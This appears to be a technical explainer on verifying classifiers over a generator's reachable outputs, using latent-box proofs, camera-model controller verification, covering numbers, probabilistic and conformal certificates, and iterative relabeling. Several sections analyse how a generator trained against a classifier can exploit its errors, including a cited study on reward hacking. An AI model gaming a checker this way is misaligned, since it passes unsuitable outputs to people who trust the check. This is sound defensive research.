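Such a proof needs no anchors or radii, and it covers the generator's pictures however far they are from the test set. The engineer can still use bound propagation with branch and bound, but with far fewer input variables. A small color picture has 3,072 values, while the generators in the proofs below have at most 64 latents.

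### A worked example with two latents

Suppose z₁ and z₂ each range from −1 to 1, and the generator's output consists of two numbers:

x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = ReLU(z₁ − z₂).

The classifier accepts an output if its score, x₁ − x₂ + 3, is above 0. Interval bounds put x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 2, so the score lies between −1 and 5. The lower limit is negative, so these bounds are inconclusive.

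If z₁ ≥ z₂, then x₂ = z₁ − z₂ and the score simplifies to 2z₂ + 3, which is at least 1. If z₁ < z₂, then x₂ = 0 and the score is z₁ + z₂ + 3, which is also at least 1. The classifier therefore accepts everything this generator can produce.

The proof works only because it includes the generator. The generator's possible outputs form a triangle with corners at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The smallest box around that triangle also contains (−2, 2), which the classifier scores −1. Verifying the classifier over this box would therefore fail because of a point that the generator can't produce.

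Many generators draw their latents from a normal distribution, so no finite box contains every possible draw. The publisher can solve this by redrawing any vector that falls outside the box. With 100 latents and limits of ±4, about 0.6% of vectors need redrawing.

### Proofs along lines in latent space

*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) introduced GenProve, a verifier for the images that a generator produces as its latents change. An earlier version, ApproxLine, appears in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020). Its tests used 64-by-64-pixel photographs of celebrities. The generator had 74,128 neurons and 32 or 64 latents, and a second network with 24,676 neurons detected 40 attributes, such as baldness.

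ApproxLine verifies the generator's outputs along a straight line between two latent vectors, such as those for a photograph and its mirror image, rather than over the whole latent box. Points along the line produce pictures of the head at intermediate angles. A ReLU network bends the line into a chain of straight segments, which ApproxLine follows from layer to layer. When the chain has too many segments, ApproxLine encloses groups of short ones in boxes. Verifiers that enclose the entire chain in one convex shape do badly because that shape includes the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end pictures, which doesn't look like a real face.

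The tool can also bound the share of the line on which the detector gives the expected answer. For 100 pairs of photographs, the upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and the computation took under 30 seconds. In another test, Mirman and colleagues added a mustache to one face and proved that 30 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole line. The attribute "no beard" stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

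A publisher who draws latents at random will almost never draw a point on a chosen line, so these proofs cover practically none of a generator's output. Covering the whole box is much harder. Halving the range of each of 64 latents once already gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pieces.

Other researchers have verified networks on different parts of latent space. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, define global correctness for networks that estimate a quantity from an image, and check it on every image a generator produces from an interval of its latent space. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) certifies classifiers along latent directions that correspond to meaningful changes in an image. Hanspal (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications*, points out that verifiers scale poorly and that a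 generator that reconstructs images badly can distort the result.

The 2026 verification competition included a test close to the publisher's problem. Ladner and colleagues describe a generator that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. The benchmark connects the generator to its discriminator, a network that judges whether an image is real and also estimates the distance. The inputs are the requested distance and four latents, all confined to small ranges, and the task is to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The two best tools proved 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

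### Controllers verified through a model of the camera

The largest proofs of this kind concern controllers that steer or brake using a camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that guides an aircraft along a runway in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Nobody can define, in terms of pixels, the images the camera might record, so they trained a generator to produce them. The generator has four hidden layers of 256 units. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latents for other variation, and returns a grayscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. Joining it to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128.

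Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the range of steering angles the controller could choose over all latents in the box. They then used the equations of motion to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. By repeating this step, they proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The aircraft settles near the center within 16 seconds if its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight ahead.

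In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) applied the approach to a car that has to brake before an obstacle. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the generators have four latents. Rounding the result to whole cells after every control step adds error, so they analyzed up to three steps at once. For the aircraft, analyzing one step at a time took 51 hours, but analyzing two steps at a time took 3,955 hours.

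*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) added a backward analysis to find the states that could lead to a collision. The table shows results for 10,000 cells of distance and speed. A cell is proved if the car stops in time from every state in it, for every image the generator can produce within its latent box, and refuted if a collision occurs in simulation.

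| Source | Images | Decisions per second | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Grayscale | 20 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | Not stated |
| Cai and colleagues | Grayscale | 10 | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 | 374 |
| Cai and colleagues | Color | 10 | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 | 3,609 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Grayscale | 20 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
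| Akinwande and colleagues | Color | 20 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The fourth row settles every cell, but only for a very small latent box. The grayscale generator draws its four latents from a standard normal distribution, and the proofs limit each one to ±0.01. A random latent falls in that range about 0.8% of the time, and all four do about four times in a billion, so the proofs exclude almost all the variety the generator can produce.

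For the color images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the generator with a smaller one of 28,591 parameters. Its single latent is the height of the sun, and the proofs cover the full range from 0 to 90 degrees. The new generator scored 0.823 on a measure of structural similarity to simulated camera images, where 1 means identical, and the old one scored 0.489. The old generator has 3.86 million parameters, and its verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 graphics processor. Many current image generators have billions of parameters and thousands of random inputs.

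Two studies reduce the work in other ways. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) covers all of a generator's latents but only a random sample of starting states, which gives a statistical guarantee for the rest. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the latents, so each physical state produces exactly one image. This makes verification easier, but the proof no longer covers variation between images of the same state.

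All of these proofs concern a model of the camera, and Akinwande and colleagues point out that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. The publisher doesn't have this problem because its generator produces the actual pictures, so a proof over the latent box applies directly to what children will see.

### Learned perturbation sets

A generator can also define the neighborhood in a pointwise certificate. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a generator g on examples of changes that lack a precise mathematical definition, such as changes in lighting. Given a picture x and a latent vector z, g returns an altered picture g(x, z). The *perturbation set* of x contains every g(x, z) for which the norm of z is at most a chosen limit.

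A certificate over this set guarantees that the classifier's prediction on x stays the same under every lighting change g can produce, even one that alters every pixel. Wong and Kolter also provide measures of how well the set matches real altered pictures, which matters because the certificate doesn't cover changes that g failed to learn.

Learned sets improve on pixel distance because they can include large changes that don't change the content. But each set is still defined around one anchor. The certified region may include a test picture under evening light, but usually not a new illustration of a different scene.

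### Proving acceptance for a generator trained to be accepted

Training the publisher's generator raises s(G(z)), the same score that the proof shows is above the threshold. Once training has raised it enough, the generator will pass, whether its pictures are suitable or score well only because of the classifier's mistakes.

The classifier in the earlier one-dimensional example wrongly accepts everything above 4. Suppose one generator produces 1 + 0.5z and another produces 9 + z, with z between −1 and 1. The first produces only good outputs, from 0.5 to 1.5, with a lowest score of 0.5. The second produces only wrongly accepted outputs, from 8 to 10, with a lowest score of 2. A verifier can prove that the classifier accepts every output of both generators, and the margin is larger for the bad one.

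The proof does rule out latents that produce rejected pictures, including rare ones that random testing could miss. But the publisher can get the same protection by running the classifier on each picture and discarding any it rejects. A proof in advance is more valuable for a braking car, which can't discard a bad decision and wait for another.

Mirman and colleagues distinguish three uses of their method. It can check a generator against a trusted detector, check a detector against a trusted generator, or, when neither can be trusted, check only that the two are consistent with each other. The publisher is in the third situation, because it trained the generator on the classifier's scores and doesn't know where the classifier is wrong.

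The camera proofs avoid this circularity. Akinwande and colleagues fitted their color generator to simulated camera images and never tuned it to the controller. They also verify whether the car's computed position reaches the obstacle, a property that isn't defined by any network's output.

Katz and colleagues trained one small generator mainly to copy the images of a larger one, and another to fool a second network, the discriminator. The second generator produced only images from between the dashes of the runway's center line. They detected this by using a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. A proof about that generator would have left out much of the runway.

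To learn about wrongly accepted outputs, the publisher needs evidence independent of the classifier's scores. It could verify the generator against a second classifier, trained on different data and never used to train or select the generator. If the proof succeeds, every output passes a test the generator wasn't trained to pass, although the two classifiers may still share some errors.

Alternatively, the publisher could check the classifier by training another generator only on pictures that reviewers labeled unsuitable, and then trying to prove that the classifier rejects everything this generator can produce. If all those outputs really are unsuitable, the proof would show that the classifier makes no mistakes on them. Reviewers would have to check a sample, because generators don't always produce what their developers intend, as Song and colleagues found with digits. The publisher's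 main generator might also produce unsuitable pictures that the second one can't, and the proof wouldn't cover those.

### Proofs and weight updates

A proof over the latent box covers only the generator's current weights, and the next update can invalidate it.

In the two-latent example, suppose the first output is w(z₁ + z₂), where w is a weight that currently equals 1. The lowest score is the smaller of 1 and 3 − 2|w|, so the classifier accepts every output as long as w is between −1.5 and 1.5. If an update raises w to 1.6, the lowest score drops to −0.2 and the proof no longer holds.

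In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025) look for a large connected region of weights in which every setting is certified to meet the specification, then project each update back into it. In the example, the region could run from −1.4 to 1.4, and the method would cut the update to 1.6 back to 1.4. The guarantee doesn't depend on the training data or algorithm. But if the specification only requires the classifier to accept the outputs, training can still move the weights within the region toward settings that produce wrongly accepted outputs, because those outputs meet the specification.

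### Language models that sample their replies

A chatbot that samples its replies has a much larger reachable set. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability, so it can produce any sequence unless the developer blocks unlikely tokens. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of length 20. If the classifier rejects even one of them, it doesn't accept everything the model can produce, so it is more useful to ask how probable a rejected reply is.

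*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt has some property. Its verifier explores a tree of partial replies and tracks the branches it hasn't resolved. Suppose the replies found to have the property have a total probability of 0.90, and those found to lack it have a total of 0.02. The remaining 0.08 is unresolved, so the property holds with a probability between 0.90 and 0.98. Further exploration narrows the range.

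On three safety tasks with five language models, BEAVER certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based verifier, while running the models fewer times. Its bounds rely on an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a reply has the property being verified. If the oracle is the classifier that the chatbot was trained against, BEAVER bounds the probability that the classifier accepts a reply, but gives no information about replies the classifier wrongly accepts.

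Long replies are harder to cover because their probability is spread over many sequences. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.9, a 200-token reply made up of those tokens has a probability of only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A verifier would have to examine an enormous number of replies to get useful bounds, unless the first few tokens already determine whether a reply has the property.

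## What covering the reachable outputs would require

A proof that the classifier accepts everything a generator can produce doesn't show that the pictures are suitable. Pointwise certificates could show this if there were enough of them, because each one extends a reviewer's judgment of an anchor to the pictures nearby. This would take three things:

- Every picture in the reachable set lies within the certified radius of some anchor.
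- A trusted reviewer has labeled that anchor, and the classifier agrees with the label.
- The true property doesn't change anywhere within the radius.

The classifier would then give any reachable picture the same label it gives the anchor. That label is correct for the anchor, and the picture has the same true label as the anchor, so the classifier would be correct on everything the generator can produce.

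Adding more anchors wouldn't cover outputs very close to the decision boundary. A certified neighborhood can't contain pictures with different verdicts, so the publisher would have to discard these outputs.

### Counting the anchors

The *covering number* of a set is the smallest number of neighborhoods of a given radius that together contain it. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. At the usual maximum-norm radius of 8/255, a neighborhood spans 16/255 of each value's range, so covering one value's range takes 16 neighborhoods. Covering all possible pictures takes one neighborhood for each combination across the 3,072 values, which is 16³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁶⁹⁹, neighborhoods.

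Covering all the pictures takes at least 16³⁰⁷² neighborhoods, however they are arranged. There are 16³⁰⁷² pictures whose values all come from 16 evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1. These levels are 1/15 apart, slightly more than the 16/255 width of a neighborhood, so no two of these pictures fit in the same neighborhood.

The Euclidean norm doesn't help much. *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets* (2019) gives a lower bound that, for a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, comes to

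√(πd) · (√(d/2πe) / r)^d.

With d = 3,072 and a radius of 1.0, this is more than 10³⁴⁶⁵.

Most of those pictures are noise that a generator with fixed weights can't produce. If it has k latents, its outputs form a set with at most k dimensions. Real photographs also seem to vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many dimensions common datasets have from the distances between neighboring images. In d dimensions, the number of neighbors within distance t grows as t^d, so a high-dimensional dataset has many neighbors at almost the same distance. If T_j is the distance to an image's j-th nearest neighbor, the estimate is

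d ≈ 1 / average of ln(T_k/T_j), for j from 1 to k − 1.

An average of 0.04 gives 25 dimensions. The result depends on the number of neighbors k, and for CIFAR-10 it ranges from 13 with k = 3 to 26 with k = 20. Pope and colleagues tested the method on dog pictures from a generator in which only 10 latents could vary, and the estimates were near 10. The method assumes that images are evenly spread within small neighborhoods, which may not be true of photographs.

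The table shows covering numbers for several of these estimates, treating each set as a flat cube 1 unit wide in every dimension.

| Set to cover | Dimensions | Maximum-norm radius | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32-by-32 color pictures | 3,072 | 8/255 | 10³⁶⁹⁹ |
| ImageNet, highest estimate | 43 | 8/255 | 6 × 10⁵¹ |
| CIFAR-10, highest estimate | 26 | 8/255 | 2 × 10³¹ |
| CIFAR-10, lowest estimate | 13 | 8/255 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
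| MNIST, highest estimate | 13 | 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| MNIST, lowest estimate | 7 | 0.1 | 78,125 |

The 78,125 neighborhoods in the last row are too few to cover the digits. If they were enough, at least 600 or so pairs among the 10,000 test images should share a neighborhood, and the images in each pair would be at most 0.2 apart. The two closest test images are 0.33 apart, so no two share a neighborhood. The number of neighborhoods has to be at least about 17 million for that to have a reasonable chance of happening.

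For a particular generator, the number of anchors needed depends on how sensitive the pixels are to the latents. Suppose each latent ranges from 0 to 1, and changing all of them by up to t changes no pixel by more than M·t. Then one anchor at the center of every latent cell of width 2r/M is enough. With 26 latents, this gives 16²⁶ anchors for M = 1, as in the table, and 160²⁶, or about 10⁵⁷, for M = 10. M is large for pictures with sharp outlines, because moving an outline slightly can turn a white pixel black.

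Training can also raise the dimension of the set of reachable outputs. Pope and colleagues raised the dimension of real datasets by adding noise to the images, and a generator that learns to add many different faint patterns would have a similar effect on its outputs.

For text, suppose a certificate allows up to five token substitutions in a 100-token reply, with a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies, and each certificate covers about 2 × 10³¹ of them, so covering them all would take at least about 10⁴³⁸ certificates. Most of these replies are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, covering the plausible replies would take at least about 10⁸⁷ certificates.

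Larger radii reduce the number of anchors needed, but still leave too many. Even at 0.106, the radius of the ideal CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier, covering 26 dimensions takes 5²⁶ anchors, or about 10¹⁸.

### Labels for the anchors

If all eight billion people on Earth each labeled one picture per second, they would finish 16¹³ anchors in about six and a half days, but 16²⁶ would take 80 trillion years. The publisher could have a second classifier label the anchors instead, but the publisher would need the same kind of evidence about that classifier.

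Some labels will also be wrong. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) points to MNIST digits that look alike to people but have different official labels. If the classifier's prediction matches a wrong label, the certificate extends the mistake to the whole neighborhood.

For photographs at a radius of 8/255, it is usually reasonable to require that the true property stay the same within each neighborhood, although a small object can be an exception. The requirement fails for text because a single substitution can change the property, as changing "not" to "now" did in the warning about berries. If no radius is safe, every text needs its own label, and the count rises from 10⁴³⁸ to 10⁴⁷⁰.

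### Regions defined by the classifier's neurons

Neighborhoods around anchors cover little partly because pictures of the same kind can be far apart in pixel distance, even though their effects on the classifier's neurons may be much more alike. Geng and colleagues therefore define regions by *activation patterns*. A ReLU neuron is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. A pattern lists some neurons that must be active and others that must be inactive, and its region contains every input that meets these conditions.

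A pattern for the digit 1 includes each neuron in a network that was in the same state for at least 99% of the training images of that digit, and it fixes the neuron in that state. The verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible input with this pattern as a 1. The pattern makes the proof easier because the verifier doesn't have to branch on neurons whose state is already fixed. The inputs with this pattern include 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 84%, while certified neighborhoods around the training images contain none of them.

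In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) enlarged the regions by removing neurons from the patterns one at a time, as long as the verifier Marabou could still complete the proof. For the digit 0, this cut the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of test images from 71.5% to 98.8%. For the digits 1 and 4, the final patterns covered 98.6% and 97.5%. Each pattern required more than 700 calls to Marabou.

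The method has not yet scaled to large networks. For VGG-19, an ImageNet network, patterns could be estimated but not verified. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 paper combined patterns with ordinary neighborhoods. At a radius of 0.12, Marabou completed the proof for three of seven images, and each proof ruled out only one of the nine wrong classes.

With these results, a publisher would need far fewer regions, but the labels would be less useful. A reviewer who approves one picture can reasonably vouch for nearly identical pictures, but not for every picture that activates the same neurons. In the 2022 experiments, 24 of the 10,000 test images followed the pattern of a digit other than their official label. Geng and colleagues attribute such cases to ambiguous images, but a publisher would have to check that.

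Enlarging the patterns could make this worse. Suppose one neuron is inactive for suitable pictures and active for unsuitable ones that the classifier also accepts. Because the classifier accepts both kinds, the proof works without this neuron, and the method may remove it from the pattern, which lets the wrongly accepted pictures into the region. A policy trained against the classifier also has an incentive to produce pictures that activate the same neurons as suitable ones.

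### Covering most of the probability

The publisher might cover only the outputs that the generator is likely to produce. Random samples can cover most of the probability and still leave some of these outputs far from any sample. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) bounds the radius of the largest ball that a set of samples can miss. If every region they miss has a probability of at most κ, this bound shrinks only in proportion to κ^(1/n) in n dimensions. For uniform samples from a 26-dimensional cube, even κ = 10⁻⁶ allows an empty neighborhood with a maximum-norm radius of 0.29, more than nine times 8/255.

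Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, avoid distances between samples altogether. They use an *ε-net*, which is a sample that contains at least one point from every region with a probability of at least ε. The regions have to come from a family chosen in advance, and the sample size depends on how flexible that family is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. According to *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a random sample is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if its size is roughly

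(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

ignoring logarithmic factors.

Blohm and colleagues keep the VC dimension small by reducing each input to two numbers, the classifier's confidence and the distance to the nearest input it labels differently. For a confidence threshold κ and a radius ρ, an input violates global robustness if its confidence is at least κ and its distance is below ρ. On a plot of the two numbers, these inputs fall in a rectangular corner. The family of all such corners has a VC dimension of 2, regardless of how many values each picture contains.

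The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the data distribution.
2. Measure the classifier's confidence on each input, and use a verifier or an attack to estimate the distance to the nearest change of verdict.
3. Choose a confidence threshold κ, and let ρ be the smallest distance among the sampled inputs that reach it.
4. Conclude that a new input with confidence of at least κ has a distance below ρ with probability less than ε/p_min, where p_min is a lower limit on the share of inputs that reach κ.

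The conclusion holds for all thresholds at once, so the engineer can choose κ after seeing the results. But with ε = 10⁻⁴, the method needs 989,534 samples, while about 53,000 would be enough to test one pair of κ and ρ fixed in advance.

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with almost 10 million parameters. They used 31,635 samples and a bound of 5% with a formal verifier, and 989,534 samples and a bound of 1% with an attack. The attack may miss the nearest input that changes the verdict, so the larger sample doesn't provide a formal guarantee about the true distances. The average time per run ranged from about 10 seconds to five hours, depending on the network and the method.

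In 211 of 230 runs, the results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. Many of the 19 exceptions came from particular splits of the data. Blohm and colleagues think the cause may be that they drew their samples by adding noise to validation images, which only approximates the true data distribution.

The method certifies that verdicts are stable with high probability, which takes much less computation than exact global verification. It doesn't use labels, so a classifier that confidently accepts unsuitable pictures can pass. The guarantee applies only to inputs from the sampled distribution, and training moves the generator away from that distribution.

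### Guarantees that allow for a shift in distribution

Blohm and colleagues extend their guarantee to a second distribution at *total variation distance* Λ from the first. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outputs. The bound rises from ε/p_min to

(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and p_min = 0.01, the original bound is 0.01. A shift of 0.001 raises it to 0.12, and a shift of 0.005 raises it above 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

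Even the weakest optimization causes a much larger shift. A single draw from the reference distribution falls in the lower-scoring half 50% of the time, but best-of-2 returns an output from that half only if both draws fall there, which happens 25% of the time. The total variation distance is therefore at least 0.25. The theorem requires p_min to be below one half, so the bound exceeds 1 for every permitted setting.

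The bound is this weak because it allows all of the shifted probability to move to outputs that violate robustness. Best-of-2 can't do that, because it at most doubles the probability of any output. A cap on likelihood ratios, like those discussed with the coverage coefficient, therefore gives a much more useful guarantee here than total variation does.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, measure the shift by *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the inputs to turn one distribution into the other. They add random noise to each input once before classifying it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a shift of Wasserstein distance w can change the accuracy by at most

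erf(w / (2√2·σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 toward 1. With σ = 0.5, the accuracy can fall by at most 20 percentage points at w = 0.25 and 68 points at w = 1. At w = 2.84, the distance that separates about two thirds of CIFAR-10 test pictures from every training picture, the limit is above 99 points.

This approach works better for changes that are simple to describe. Kumar and colleagues also measure distance by how strongly a transformation changes an image's colors, even if it changes every pixel. For one kind of color shift, they certified 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 however large the shift was. Such a certificate would be useful against a generator that only learned to tint its images.

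The certificate assumes that each input keeps its true label when it changes. Kumar and colleagues define the distance between inputs with different labels as infinite. If training raises the share of unsuitable pictures from 1% to 2%, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is therefore infinite, and the certificate gives no protection. It covers changes in the pictures' appearance when the mix of suitable and unsuitable pictures stays the same, but the publisher is most concerned about a rise in the unsuitable share.

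The low-compute certificates from Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration samples, and training the generator also breaks that assumption. Even without a shift, their 5% limit on false approvals applies only to the average over possible calibration sets and inputs, so the rate can be higher for a particular calibration set or type of picture. The calculation treats the next input as a failure, so certifying a rate α takes at least 1/α − 1 calibration inputs even if none of them fails, which is 19 inputs for 5% and 999,999 for one in a million.

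### Labeling the final policy's outputs

The publisher can avoid the shift by waiting until training ends and then sampling the policy it will use. Reviewers label n random pictures that the classifier accepted. As with the reference policy, if they find no unsuitable pictures, the upper limit on the unsuitable share of accepted pictures is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if they find one and about 6.3/n if they find two.

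The sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, how the publisher trained the generator, or any certificates. Reviewing 3,000 pictures at ten seconds each takes a little over eight hours and can establish a limit of 0.1%. Reviewing three million at the same pace takes more than 8,000 hours and can establish a limit of one in a million.

A limit of 0.1% may still be too high, because a publisher that uses 100,000 pictures a year could stay within it and still print 100 unsuitable ones. Reviewers may also miss some unsuitable pictures. If they miss one in five, the limit rises from 3/n to about 3.75/n.

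The publisher also has to choose the policy before seeing the test results. If it tests 20 checkpoints and picks one that passes, bad checkpoints have up to 20 chances to pass by luck. Allowing each checkpoint a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5% corrects for this and raises the limit to about 6/n. The sample also has to reflect actual use, so if customers will request particular scenes, the test should use requests like theirs.

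### Conformal prediction for designed outputs

Labels from the reference policy can still be useful after training if the publisher knows how much more likely each output has become. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of information to estimate the uncertainty of predictions about newly designed proteins. The situation resembles the publisher's because researchers train a model on labeled proteins and then use it to choose new ones with high predicted scores, for which the model may be unreliable. Labels are expensive because each one requires a laboratory experiment.

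Ordinary *conformal prediction* gives a set of plausible labels for a new input. It compares the model's error on each candidate label with the model's errors on labeled examples, and keeps the candidate unless its error is unusually large. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples, a 90% set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

Fannjiang and colleagues adapt this to designed inputs by giving each example the weight

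design probability / training probability.

The weights give more influence to examples that resemble the designed inputs. Because the model that chooses the design distribution depends on the labeled data, the full method recalculates the weights for every candidate value. With enough labels, researchers can make the calculation much simpler by holding some examples out of training and using only those for the comparison. Either way, they must know or estimate the probability of each input under both the training and design distributions, and the design process must produce only inputs that were possible under the training distribution.

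The first experiment used 8,192 fluorescent protein variants that had already been measured in the laboratory. Each design was drawn from these variants with probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is the variant's predicted brightness and λ sets the strength of optimization. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form. The 90% sets contained the true value about 90% to 92% of the time, but they widened as λ increased. With 96 training examples and λ = 4, many sets included the entire range of possible brightness values.

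The second experiment used more than 8.5 million labeled variants of a viral protein, with 10,000 reserved for the comparison. Almost none of the sets were infinite under weak optimization, but more than 17% were at the highest setting, λ = 7. A set becomes infinite when the new input's weight is too large a share of the total. With 10,000 examples whose weights average 1, a 90% set becomes infinite when the new weight exceeds about 1,100. An infinite set at least serves as a warning, and the publisher could discard any picture that produced one.

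The 90% figure is an average over all designed inputs, so it doesn't apply to a subset selected for having promising sets. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, warn that using the sets to select a policy also invalidates the guarantee, because the choice then depends on the same data. Their alternative calibrates the policy itself. It limits how much likelier than under a safe policy any output can become, by giving output y a probability proportional to

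min(π(y), β·π₀(y)),

where π is the optimized policy and π₀ the safe one. The method starts with a small β, which keeps the policy close to the safe one, and raises it step by step. At each step, it uses labeled outputs from the safe policy to estimate the failure rate, and adds an allowance in case the next output fails. It stops before the total exceeds the publisher's chosen limit.

Suppose 1,000 labeled outputs have weights totaling 1,000, and two of the outputs are unsuitable. If both have the largest possible weight of 10, the estimate is (20 + 10)/1,010, or about 3%. If the largest weight rises to 20, both still have it, and the total stays the same, the estimate is (40 + 20)/1,020, or about 5.9%. A publisher with a limit of 5% would have to stop at a largest weight somewhere between 10 and 20.

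Prinster and colleagues prove that the average failure rate stays within the limit, apart from a term that depends on how much β would change if one labeled example were different. The proof assumes exact weights, which they approximate in practice. In a test that optimized artificial sequences designed to resemble biological ones, more than 80% of the outputs became infeasible without this method. With it, the failure rate stayed under control, and a moderate limit slightly improved the best sequences found, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts.

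The safe policy must already meet the limit, so the publisher can't use this method to make an unsafe generator safe. The number of labels also restricts how low the limit can be. With 1,000 labels, the allowance for the next output is about 0.1% even if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy changes.

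## Repeating certification as the policy changes

The publisher can't certify every picture the generator might produce, but training produces only some of them, and the publisher can track which ones. The publisher can train the generator for a while, ask reviewers to label pictures outside the certified region, retrain the classifier on those labels, certify it again and resume training the generator. Each round extends the certified region toward the pictures the generator currently produces most often.

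### The loop and its choices

One round has five steps:

1. Train the policy against the current classifier for a fixed number of steps.
2. Draw outputs from the policy and use the distance check to find those outside the certified region.
3. Have reviewers label some of these outputs.
4. Retrain the classifier on all the labels collected so far.
5. Certify the new classifier around the old anchors and the newly labeled outputs.

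The publisher has to decide how long each round lasts. With short rounds, the publisher can catch mistakes before the policy has moved far, but every round needs new certificates. At the speed *RRISE* reports for smoothing on ImageNet, certifying 10,000 anchors takes about 300 GPU hours. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier that saves time by starting from the branches it used in the proof for the previous network. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) uses the old certificates to guide retraining, so they are likely, but not certain, to hold for the new network.

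Reviewers can't label everything, so the publisher must also choose which outputs they see. The distance check barely narrows the choice, because at current radii almost every output is outside the region. The publisher can sample outputs at random to estimate how often the classifier is wrong, or pick the highest-scoring ones to see what training is about to reinforce. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for comparisons between the behavior of the current policy and that of a reference policy. When they replaced half of these with comparisons between two runs of the current policy, learning generally became less stable and needed more labels, although the final result improved in one environment.

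Finally, the publisher can continue training the current policy or restart from the original one. Continuing saves compute, but the policy keeps any bad behavior it has learned.

The loop could end when reviewers find no wrongly accepted outputs in a round, but as with testing several checkpoints, each round gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. This rule can also fail because the policy didn't search hard enough for outputs the classifier wrongly accepts, and a larger sample of its outputs wouldn't reveal that.

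### A bound on the number of rounds

Suppose that after every round, the classifier labels every old and new anchor correctly and has a certificate of radius r at each one. Suppose also that the true property is constant within r of each anchor. The classifier is then correct within r of every anchor, so the next output it wrongly accepts must be more than r from all of them.

Let y₁, y₂, … be one wrongly accepted output from each round. Each becomes an anchor, so for any two rounds i < t,

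d(y_t, y_i) > r.

The *packing number* of the reachable set, P(r), is the largest number of points that fit in it with every two more than r apart (*r-separated*). The loop can therefore find new failures in at most P(r) rounds.

This number is at least as large as the covering number N(r), the number of neighborhoods needed to cover the same set:

N(r) ≤ P(r) ≤ N(r/2).

For the first inequality, we take a largest r-separated set. Every other point is within r of one of its members, because otherwise we could add that point, so neighborhoods of radius r around the members cover the whole set. For the second, we cover the set with neighborhoods of radius r/2. Two points in the same neighborhood are at most r apart, so each neighborhood contains at most one of the separated points.

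For a cube with side length 1 and a maximum-norm radius r of 8/255, the packing number is 32 to the power of the dimension. The lowest dimension estimate for CIFAR-10 is 13, which gives a bound of about 4 × 10¹⁹ rounds. At one round per second, they would take more than a trillion years. With 26 dimensions, the bound is about 10³⁹. If reviewers find 1,000 failures per round that are more than r from each other, the bound is 1,000 times smaller, which is still about 4 × 10¹⁶ rounds for 13 dimensions.

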